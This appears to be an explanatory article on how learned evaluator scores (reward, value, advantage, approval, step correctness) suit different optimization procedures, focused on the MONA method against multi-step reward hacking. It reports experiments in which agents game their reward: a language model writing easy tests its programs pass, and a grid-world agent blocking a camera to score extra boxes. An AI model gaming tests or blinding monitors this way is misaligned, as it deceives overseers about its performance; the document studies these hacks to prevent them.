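# Matching the Optimization Procedure to What a Learned Evaluator Represents

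## What an evaluator's score can stand for, and the ways to use it

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score actions, states, or partial or finished outputs. Researchers build one when nobody can write down the scoring rule or when people could not judge every case themselves. Evaluators may score the lines of a mathematical solution, a chatbot's replies, or the position of a robot arm. An optimization procedure then uses the score, for example to pick the highest-scoring action, keep the best of many drafts, or train a second model to maximize the score.

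A score of 0.8 could be the reward for a single step, the chance that the whole task will succeed, or the probability that one line of algebra contains no mistake. A procedure that works with one of these quantities may produce useless or harmful behaviour with another. In practice, people often use one evaluator in several procedures. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a single evaluator of mathematical reasoning both to rank finished solutions and to reward a language model step by step during training. Both uses helped. Training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, and ranking its solutions afterwards raised it to 89.1%. Using a score without matching the procedure closely to what it represents is therefore not always harmful, and the task is to find out when it is.

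The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, the payment for that single step, and passes to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π. The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward, with later rewards shrunk by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

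G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

Text generation fits the same scheme. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat the problem and the reasoning written so far as the state, and the next reasoning step as the action. The language model's distribution over next steps is its policy. Transitions are deterministic because each new state is the old text with the chosen step added. The reward is usually 0 until the end, when a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match.

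The running example is a much smaller task with two states, A and B. In A, the action "go" leads to B and "stay" leads back to A. In B, "finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and "back" leads to A. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. The best plan is "go" and then "finish".

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Optimal action value | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
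| A | go | B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| B | finish | end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | back | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

### The quantities behind a score

Only one entry in the reward column is nonzero. An agent in state A has no reason to prefer "go" to "stay" unless it considers what follows as well as the immediate reward.

Value does this. The value of a state is the expected return when a named policy π carries on from there, and the action value is the expected return when the agent first takes a given action and then follows π:

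Vπ(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Qπ(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π] = E[r + γVπ(s′)]

In the example, the optimal policy collects a reward of 1 immediately from B, so B has an optimal value of 1. From A, the same reward arrives one step later, so A has an optimal value of 0.9. "Stay" and "back" both put the agent in A one step later, and it acts optimally from there, so each has an action value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

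A value is a forecast about a task and a policy together, so the policy has to be named. If a coin toss decides every action, the value of A falls to about 0.65, the value of B falls to about 0.79, and the action value of "go" drops from 0.9 to 0.71. Under a policy that always turns back at B, both states are worth 0. A forecast made for one policy can therefore be badly wrong for another, even though the task is the same.

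The advantage is the difference between the two kinds of value:

Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the advantage as the benefit of taking action a and then following π, compared with following π from the start. No action can beat the baseline under the optimal policy, so the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. Under a poor policy, advantages can be positive. For example, "go" has an advantage of about +0.06 under the coin toss. In mathematical reasoning, where the only reward comes at the end, Setlur and colleagues point out that the advantage of a step is the change it makes to the probability of a correct final answer, and they call this change progress.

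Approval also looks ahead, but the foresight belongs to an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define it as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and have the agent choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

with no term for later steps. In state A, an overseer who knows that the payment lies beyond B would approve of "go" over "stay". The overseer might give them 1 and 0, or 0.7 and 0.6, since nothing ties the numbers to an expected return. There is one firm restriction: approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. Its purpose is to limit reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score and is not what the designer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish hacks that consist of a single bad action from hacks that need several steps working together, and approval with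 one-step optimization targets the multi-step kind. A single action that fools the overseer still pays.

Step correctness, finally, concerns the step itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) writes it as the probability

P(cₜ = 1 | problem, steps 1 to t)

where cₜ is 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is not. The definition becomes murky after the first mistake, because it is unclear what a correct inference from a false line would be, and researchers therefore often mark only the position of the first error.

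Correctness, value and advantage can differ even on ordinary reasoning steps. A line that merely restates the question is correct, and its value is high because a strong model can still solve the problem after it, but its advantage is 0 because the chance of success is unchanged. A wrong line that the model later repairs has a correctness of 0 but may also have a high value. The term "process reward model", the usual name for an evaluator that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, does not distinguish between these quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that some authors use it for a judge of correctness and others for what is really a value function. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts such models into correctness-based and value-based ones, with potential-based shaping as another category. One therefore has to check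 a model's training labels, rather than its name, to know what its score represents.

### How the labels decide what the model learns

Human judgements of single steps come closest to correctness. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers marked each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels, and supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. These labels also include some judgement of usefulness, because a positive mark required a step to be "correct and reasonable", while a valid step that was a poor suggestion could be marked neutral.

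Such labels are expensive, and many researchers replace them with rollouts. A language model, the completer, continues the solution K times from the step in question, and a program checks how many of the continuations reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual ways to turn the result into a label y. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's score r for each step is then trained to minimize the cross-entropy

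−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

summed over steps. For inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart, the score that minimizes this loss is the average label. With soft labels that average is the completer's success rate p, in other words the completer's value. With hard labels it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the chance that at least one of K attempts works. A step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of a positive hard label when K is 8.

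Neither number measures whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) states that an evaluator trained this way therefore estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer. A better completer would give the same step a different label.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They trained evaluators on rollout labels, another language model's verdicts, and the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. In one test, the evaluators chose the best of eight finished solutions, and scores were averaged over seven benchmarks. In the other, ProcessBench, the evaluators had to find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that the solution had no errors.

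| Source of labels | Training samples | Correct answer when choosing 1 of 8 | Score at locating errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotation | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three evaluators rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ little in choosing solutions, and taking the most common answer beat all three, at 66.2%. The gaps are much larger in locating errors. The human labels covered a different set of solutions, so that row does not isolate the effect of labelling, but the rollout and judge rows used the same solutions and still differ by more than six points. An evaluator of future success can be reasonably good at picking answers but weak at finding mistakes, as one would expect if it had learned a value.

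Preferences are another common source. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent at work in a game or a simulated robot task and asked which they preferred. To learn from such answers one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the evaluator's scores over the steps of segments 1 and 2. The model then sets

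P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and training adjusts the scores until the observed choices are as likely as possible. Only the difference R₁ − R₂ matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Take the segments "go, finish" and "stay, go" from the example. Their rewards sum to 1 and 0, so the model predicts that people will prefer "go, finish" 73% of the time.

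Adding 1 to every score changes the sums to 3 and 2, but their difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. In general, adding a constant c to every score adds kc to both sums when both segments have k steps. This cancels in the difference, so c can't be inferred from any number of such preferences. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this constant is undetermined and rescale their learned rewards to an average of zero. The constant cancels only because the segments are equally long. "Finish" alone and "go, finish" both sum to 1, so they are equally likely to be chosen. Adding 1 to every score makes the sums 2 and 3, and the predicted chance of choosing "finish" falls to 27%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if people really chose by this formula, unlimited comparisons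 between segments of every length would determine the reward of every possible step.

People may not choose by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that preferences reflect how far each action falls short of the best one. If so, the same training procedure yields an advantage rather than a reward.

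Labels can also apply to a whole answer. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a finished solution is correct. Since the check usually covers only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a success. Chatbot developers have instead used comparisons between complete replies. Knox and colleagues observe that this treats an entire reply as one action and optimizes it as though γ were 0, even though the conversation continues. This problem doesn't arise for a finished answer to a self-contained problem, because no rewards follow it and the final reward therefore equals the return, but the label still doesn't directly evaluate a partial answer.

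### The ways to use a score

One-step selection takes the action with the highest score in the current state, without considering later scores. It therefore needs scores that rank the actions in each state correctly. Optimal action values do this, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the optimal policy can be read directly from them. In A, the agent picks the action worth 0.9 over the one worth 0.81, and in B it picks the action worth 1 over the one worth 0.81. Advantages give the same choices because they subtract the same state value from every action value in a state. Immediate rewards are tied in A, so they cannot determine the choice there.

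Reranking, or best-of-N, generates N finished candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being right, eight candidates and a perfect evaluator give a 57% chance of a right answer. When an evaluator scores each step, the rule for combining those scores into one depends on what they represent. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue against multiplying scores that come from rollouts, because these are successive forecasts of the same final outcome, and the forecast at the last step is already based on the whole solution.

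An agent can add up the scores as reward and learn a policy that maximizes their discounted sum, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An early action then gets credit for the later scores it makes possible. Christiano and colleagues use their learned evaluator this way. The absolute level of the scores matters as well as their order, because a longer episode adds more terms to the sum. If the scores do not actually represent reward, the agent can raise its total by delaying. *SeekJudge* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that length alone does not raise an attempt's score.

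Shaping keeps the task's own reward and adds a term that makes learning easier. In potential-based shaping, the evaluator supplies a function Φ of the state, and the agent receives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at each step, with Φ equal to 0 where the episode ends. The extra payment is the discounted change in Φ, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged by a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The evaluator affects how quickly the agent learns, and even a poor Φ does not alter what counts as optimal.

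Planning or search tries out sequences of actions before committing to one. A planner with a model of the environment can simulate n steps, add up the rewards along the way and use the evaluator for everything beyond:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Looking one step ahead from A gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "go" and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for "stay". Beam search, a common method for text, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores all the results and keeps the best. Both methods use scores to compare different states, which is harder than ordering the actions within one state.

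### Which quantity suits which use

Skalse and colleagues provide a test for whether labels suit their intended use. Several reward functions will usually fit the same data equally well, and the data are sufficient for an application if all of those functions lead to the same result in it. For instance, preferences between segments of equal length don't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. That doesn't matter for one-step selection, because the constant never changes which action scores highest. It does matter when scores are summed over episodes of varying length, because the constant then rewards or penalizes each additional step.

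The table below applies the same kind of reasoning to the quantities themselves. Its entries follow from the definitions and assume exact scores, so experiments still need to test them. "Value" covers both state and action values.

| The score stands for | One-step selection | Reranking | Adding up as reward | Potential-based shaping | Planning or search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Only if later steps do not matter | Yes, summed over the candidate | Yes | Not as Φ; it is the reward that shaping adds to | Yes, for the simulated steps |
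| Value | Yes, with action values | Yes, with the score at the last step | No; it counts the same future again at every step | Yes, with state values as Φ | Yes, at the last state |
| Optimal advantage | Yes | Yes, summed, if candidates share a starting state | Yes, if the best action scores 0 in every state | Not as Φ; it depends on the action | Not for comparing last states |
| Approval | Yes | Only if the overseer judges whole candidates | No; it restores the incentive for multi-step hacks | Only if it takes the form of a change in Φ | No, for the same reason as adding up |
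| Step correctness | Rules out errors, does not measure progress | Yes, as a product or minimum | No; it pays for extra correct steps | No | Removes faulty branches, does not measure progress |
| Rating of a whole answer | Yes, if the answer is a single action | Yes | Yes, paid once at the end | No, without scores for partial answers | Only for completed branches |

As the advantage row shows, advantages can be used to choose an action within a state but not to compare states. "Go" in A and "finish" in B both have an advantage of 0, because each is the best action available. A planner that used these advantages to compare last states would rate A and B equally, even though B is better.

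For the value row, choosing the action with the highest value under some policy π is guaranteed to do at least as well as π, but it may not be optimal. In the example, the values of the coin-toss policy happen to give the right action in both states. But under the policy that always turns back at B, "go" and "stay" both have a value of 0, so an agent that relied on those values would have no reason to leave A.

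### What the score means and where it is accurate

An evaluator can also represent the right quantity but get it wrong on some inputs. Suppose an evaluator learned the optimal action values of the example from data in which nobody ever took "back", and it gives this action 1.1 when the true value is 0.81. One-step selection is a proper use of action values, but the agent still turns back at B, comes to B again, and circles forever with a return of 0. More data on "back" would fix this. So would a policy that never proposed "back", because an error does no harm on an input the evaluator never has to rank. If all four action values are exactly right but an agent adds them up as reward, it again learns never to finish. More data won't help in that case because the values contain no error to correct.

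The two faults can look identical from outside, so it helps to ask about them separately. Their effects also depend on how the score is used. In reranking, the evaluator scores only what the generator produces. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generator throughout and directed their labellers towards wrong solutions that the current evaluator rated highly, which are the ones that would mislead a best-of-N choice. Training a policy on the score demands more of the evaluator, because the policy changes in response and produces new kinds of behaviour to score. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while the agent learned, and report that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That remedy requires people who can recognize the bad behaviour when they see it. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people always will, since reinforcement learning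 can find strategies that no human understands and that lead into unfamiliar states.

A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the next state and are learned from data that determine no more than the action values in one environment. They prove that if an action has different consequences in a second environment, such data place essentially no constraint on its expected reward there. A reward that is faultless in the training environment can therefore be arbitrary where the agent has to use it, even with unlimited data.

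## Choosing one step at a time

One-step selection is the simplest way to act on an evaluator's scores. Each score must already reflect a step's later consequences, because the agent never adds up scores or simulates later steps.

### What the score has to get right

The best action in each state must have the highest score. The table gives five sets of scores for the running example, where the best plan is to "go" from A to B and then "finish" for a reward of 1.

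| Score | go (in A) | stay (in A) | finish (in B) | back (in B) | Resulting choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | tie, finish |
| Optimal action value | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | go, finish |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.19 | go, finish |
| Action value under coin tosses | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | go, finish |
| Invented ratings | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | go, finish |

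Immediate reward leaves a tie in A. All the other scores produce the best plan, even though most of their values differ. The invented ratings even put both actions in A above both actions in B, although B is the better state. A search that used these ratings to compare the two states would wrongly prefer A, but one-step selection never compares them.

If the agent can consider every action, the evaluator only has to rank the best one first. But a language model usually samples a few possible next steps, and the best one may not be among them. The evaluator then has to rank the steps that were sampled, which may mean choosing between two mediocre ones.

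A distorted scale can preserve the order of steps and still make the choice between them unreliable. An evaluator trained on hard labels from K rollouts learns 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the completer's success rate. This rises with p, so the more promising step always scores higher. But when K is 8, steps with success rates of 50% and 90% score 0.996 and almost exactly 1. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.004, so a small error in the evaluator can reverse their order.

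### Acting greedily on another policy's values

Evaluators trained on rollouts learn the values of a completer that may be far from optimal. Choosing the highest such score is still sound, by a classic result called the policy improvement theorem. Take any policy π, and let π′ be the greedy policy that picks, in every state, the action with the highest Qπ. Then

Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state s.

The proof starts from the fact that Vπ(s) is the average of Qπ(s, a) over the actions π might take. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so

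Vπ(s) ≤ maxₐ Qπ(s, a)

The right-hand side is the expected return from following π′ for one step and π from then on. The same inequality holds in the next state, so following π′ for two steps before returning to π is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating this argument replaces π with π′ at every step without lowering the expected return.

In the running example, acting greedily on the coin-toss values raises the value of A from 0.65 to 0.9 and the value of B from 0.79 to 1, which is optimal. Other starting policies need more rounds. Under the policy that always turns back at B, the two actions in A tie, so the greedy policy may finish from B but stay in A forever. Under that new policy, "go" is worth 0.9 and "stay" is worth 0, so a second round of greedy choices gives the best plan. The second round requires re-estimating the action values for the new policy, so a frozen evaluator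 provides only one round of improvement.

For a language model, the theorem means that always picking the step with the highest completer success rate does at least as well as using the completer alone. This is still true if the candidates are a few steps sampled from the completer, since the best of several samples is on average at least as good as one. It may not be true if another model proposes the candidates, because they could all be worse than what the completer would have written.

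### How small errors add up

Learned scores are never exact. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much return a greedy agent can lose as a result. Suppose that every estimated action value lies within ε of the optimal one. The agent's expected return then falls short of the optimum by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

from any starting state.

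To see why, suppose the agent takes action b when a is best, because its estimate for b is at least as high as its estimate for a. The estimate for a can be at most ε too low and the estimate for b at most ε too high, so b is truly worse by at most 2ε. The agent may then make the same kind of mistake in the next state, where losses count γ times as much. If L is the largest possible loss from any state, then L ≤ 2ε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

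With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2. In a task whose only reward is a 1 at the end, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound rules out no policy.

The worst case can happen. In state A of the running example, "go" is worth 0.9 and "stay" 0.81. If the evaluator underrates "go" by 0.045 and overrates "stay" by the same amount, both score 0.855. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way stays in A forever and earns nothing, so it loses 0.9, which is exactly 2 × 0.045 / (1 − 0.9). Each wrong choice loses only 0.09, but the agent repeats it at every step. If the errors were slightly smaller, the agent would choose correctly and lose nothing. The gap between the best action and the runner-up therefore matters as much as the size of the error.

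The argument depends only on comparisons between actions in the same state. If an evaluator rates every action in a state 5 points too high, its choices there do not change, so one can subtract that shared amount before measuring ε. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, as in most mathematical reasoning, the same argument gives a limit of 2εH. With 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the probability of a correct answer could fall by up to 0.4.

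Singh and Yee also treat an evaluator that scores states, with the agent looking one step ahead using known rewards and transition probabilities. The limit is then 2γε / (1 − γ). If the agent's reward estimates are also wrong by up to α, the limit is (2γε + 2α) / (1 − γ). The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a shorter proof for action values. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to tasks in which the worst outcome counts. There are related bounds for looking several steps ahead.

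These limits are harder to use in practice because measuring ε requires the unknown optimal values. One can instead recompute each state's value from the rewards and the estimated values of the states that follow, and record the largest change, δ. Then ε is at most δ / (1 − γ). The guaranteed limit on the loss now includes the factor 1 / (1 − γ) twice, so with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is about 200.

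Singh and Yee warn that an agent can have a nearly optimal return and still fail completely. If the goal is ten steps away and γ is 0.5, reaching it is worth about 0.001 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much return.

### Why repeated choices lead to unfamiliar states

The bound assumes the error is at most ε in every state. Training data cannot ensure this, because an evaluator learns from the states that an earlier policy visited, and its errors elsewhere may be much larger.

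An agent that looks only one step ahead can still end up far from familiar states, because each action helps determine the next state and so the next set of actions the evaluator must score. Greedy choice is also more likely to select an action with an inflated score than an equally good action with an accurate one. If each step carries a 2% chance of leaving the familiar states, the chance of leaving at least once in 50 steps is 64%. Once the agent has left, the small ε measured on familiar states no longer describes the evaluator, and the agent may go further astray.

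Collecting fresh labels from the states the agent reaches would help, as would keeping candidates close to the training data. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the agent may learn to seek out strange situations if they lead to high rewards later.

### Approval in place of later rewards

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It relies on the overseer's judgment of which actions will turn out well, rather than pursuing later rewards itself. A careless overseer would then tend to produce a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal could work hard against its designers.

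Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, turns a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar and colleagues set its objective beside that of ordinary reinforcement learning. In state s, the two methods train the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

ordinary: r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA thus amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0 on the combined reward. In practice, the developers let the agent complete whole episodes, cut the record into episodes of a single step, add the approval to each reward if it is not there already, and train as usual. The agent still acts over many steps, but a reward at step 5 no longer strengthens what it did at step 1.

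In principle, MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the discounted value of the next state under an optimal policy, because reward plus approval is then the optimal action value. If approval instead reflects what an expert could achieve from the next state, MONA is one round of policy improvement on the expert, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that it does at least as well as perfect imitation of that expert.

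These results require approval to be on the same scale as reward. In state A, where both rewards are 0, any approval that favours "go" is enough to select it. In B, the reward is 1 for "finish" and 0 for "back", so an overseer who rated "back" 1.5 points above "finish" would reverse the choice, but one who rated it 0.5 points higher would not. An overseer who only ranks actions doesn't give enough information to add approval to reward.

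### Which incentives disappear

Farquhar and colleagues define a hack as multi-step if at least two of its steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the high return. An agent that disables a sensor and later exploits the blind spot commits a multi-step hack, while a chatbot that flatters the user in one reply to win a better rating needs only a single step. The multi-step hack is harder to catch because the early step can spoil the evaluation of the later one.

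The incentive theorem for MONA uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to something the agent is trained to maximize. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from each action through the later states to all the later rewards, so an agent can gain by arranging a later state in which rewards are easy to collect. MONA excludes later rewards from what the agent is trained to maximize when choosing the current action. The agent therefore has control incentives on the current step's state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards.

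Because MONA rewards approval, an agent can still gain from a single action that fools the overseer. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, which does not determine what a trained agent will do. An agent may happen to carry out the first half of a multi-step hack because that half looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore state that MONA does not guarantee protection against multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimization.

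### What approval may depend on

The theorem also relies on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe. The overseer could ask whether the action would help if the overseer personally had to finish the task. This is very safe but limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. They expect that the overseer should more often predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, since recognizing a good plan is easier than producing one. The overseer could also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, but those forecasters might care only about the measured result.

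Further along, the overseer runs the task forward in a simulator before judging the action. At the far end, the overseer lets the agent finish in the real world, observes the rewards and makes the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes the benefit entirely. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from actual outcomes, and multi-step hacking came back even though the agent optimized only one step at a time.

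This restriction excludes the rollout labels used in *Math-Shepherd* and similar work, because a completer's success rate is a measured outcome. The policy improvement theorem supports using that rate to choose steps. But the rate is unsuitable as a safeguard against multi-step hacking, because a step can score well by setting up a hack that the completer then carries out. Choosing effective steps and preventing multi-step hacking therefore require different evaluators, even though the agent selects actions the same way in both cases.

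### An agent that writes its own tests

The clearest test of MONA with a language model is a two-step programming task. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten test cases, then writes a program. Its reward depends on the share of its own tests that the program passes. Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to represent work in which people depend on an agent to help measure its own performance.

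A frozen copy of the publicly available model scores the tests from 0 to 1. It checks whether each test uses valid inputs and expects the correct output, but not whether the tests cover the problem, which makes a two-step hack possible. For a problem that asks whether a triangle is isosceles, ten tests with isosceles triangles would all be valid and correct, and a program that always answered "true" would pass them. Writing the easy tests brings no extra reward by itself, and the program would fail good tests, so only the two steps together increase the reward.

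Both training methods used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also strengthened the choice of tests. The test score had a weight of 0.1 relative to the program score. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests and easy tests both earn full marks for correctness, and that the agent's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. If one ignores small penalties for length and formatting, the totals that train the test-writing step are:

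| Tests written | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA favors neither easy nor varied tests, so any tendency the model already has to write varied tests can survive.

The results followed this pattern over ten random seeds for each method. With ordinary training, the agent came to write simple tests that were easy to satisfy. It reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests that it had not written. MONA scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues also checked that both agents had tried the hack during training, so a failure to discover it does not explain why MONA avoided it.

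This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the rewards were the same and nobody had to detect the hack. It's weaker evidence about how often such hacks arise in practice. The model was already so good at these problems that the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement through training. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the agent explored. The task also has only two steps, and a judge of correctness happened to give enough guidance for the first one. In a task where useful early steps don't earn their own reward, an agent trained this way would have no reason to take them unless someone supplied approval that took later benefits into account.

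### Longer horizons in a grid world

Camera Dropbox, a toy world based on an idea by Stuart Armstrong, allows longer plans. An agent moves around a grid, usually 4×4, and can push boxes into a hole in one corner. Each box in the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera's view with a box and then putting two boxes in the hole.

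An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. Two boxes therefore yield a return of at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour yields less than 1. Any method that maximizes this reward over a long enough horizon will block the camera rather than behave as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues first solved the task with a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They used the value of each state under the resulting policy as the approval. They then varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimizes. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

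With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often, because the optimization could now connect the early push with the second box. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent failed at the task more often at short horizons and needed a longer one to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking. Finding that horizon in a real task would be harder, since a designer who cannot detect hacks cannot tell when the horizon is too long.

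Removing the approval made the short-sighted agent less competent, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Much of the protection against hacking thus comes from limiting the horizon, while approval makes the agent useful. Performance does not always change smoothly with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because the path that looks best over two steps leads to a worse outcome.

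The overseer who gave approval in this experiment already knew that a second box was wrong. The grid world therefore shows how the horizon matters when good approval is available, but not how to obtain it.

### Learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes up that question. It starts from result files released with the original code, then replaces the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimate the probability that the episode shows the intended behaviour and the probability that it shows hacking, given the state, action and time. The approval is the difference between the two.

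| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released runs | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval, released runs | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The released runs match the original account, although rereading saved results is a weaker check than retraining the agents. The run with learned approval never hacked, but it also did what the designers wanted in only about one in eight episodes. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach a coherent policy.

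The limited training budget makes the result hard to interpret. The learned-approval runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, and most configurations had only one random seed. The best run had about 1/650 of the training used for the released results. More training might bring back the missing competence or the hacking. Training with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps would help show whether the evaluator is poor or the agent is undertrained.

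The classifiers also learned from examples in which someone had identified the hack. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't identify the hack. A harder test would use a learned overseer that has no knowledge of camera blocking and is trained for a million steps.

### Objections and replies

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, without planning across steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single actions are usually easier to evaluate than long strategies, and that designers should make each step no larger than they can judge accurately. Part of the problem then becomes choosing the step size. One action by a very capable system could do serious harm, and the researchers concede that steps short enough to be safe might severely constrain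 such a system.

The loss in performance is harder to avoid. An agent trained on approval will not learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, however well the strategy works. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. MONA needs an overseer who can tell many moves ahead what leads to a win, while ordinary reinforcement learning only needs a judge who can recognize a won game.

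Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue that it is acceptable in some settings. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if no one understands it. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit an error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring and correcting the reward were enough. The case for MONA becomes stronger as agents become more capable and their hacks harder to see.

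A deeper objection is that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Richard Ngo raised this in a 2020 critique of myopic training, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. If overseers approve of actions for their long-term effects, an agent will predict that approval better by reasoning about those effects. A language model may also have learned to plan from human writing or acquired goals in earlier training, and could pursue a hack that its latest training never rewarded.

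There is a mathematical side to this. Any score M(s, a) is the optimal action value for some reward, namely

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

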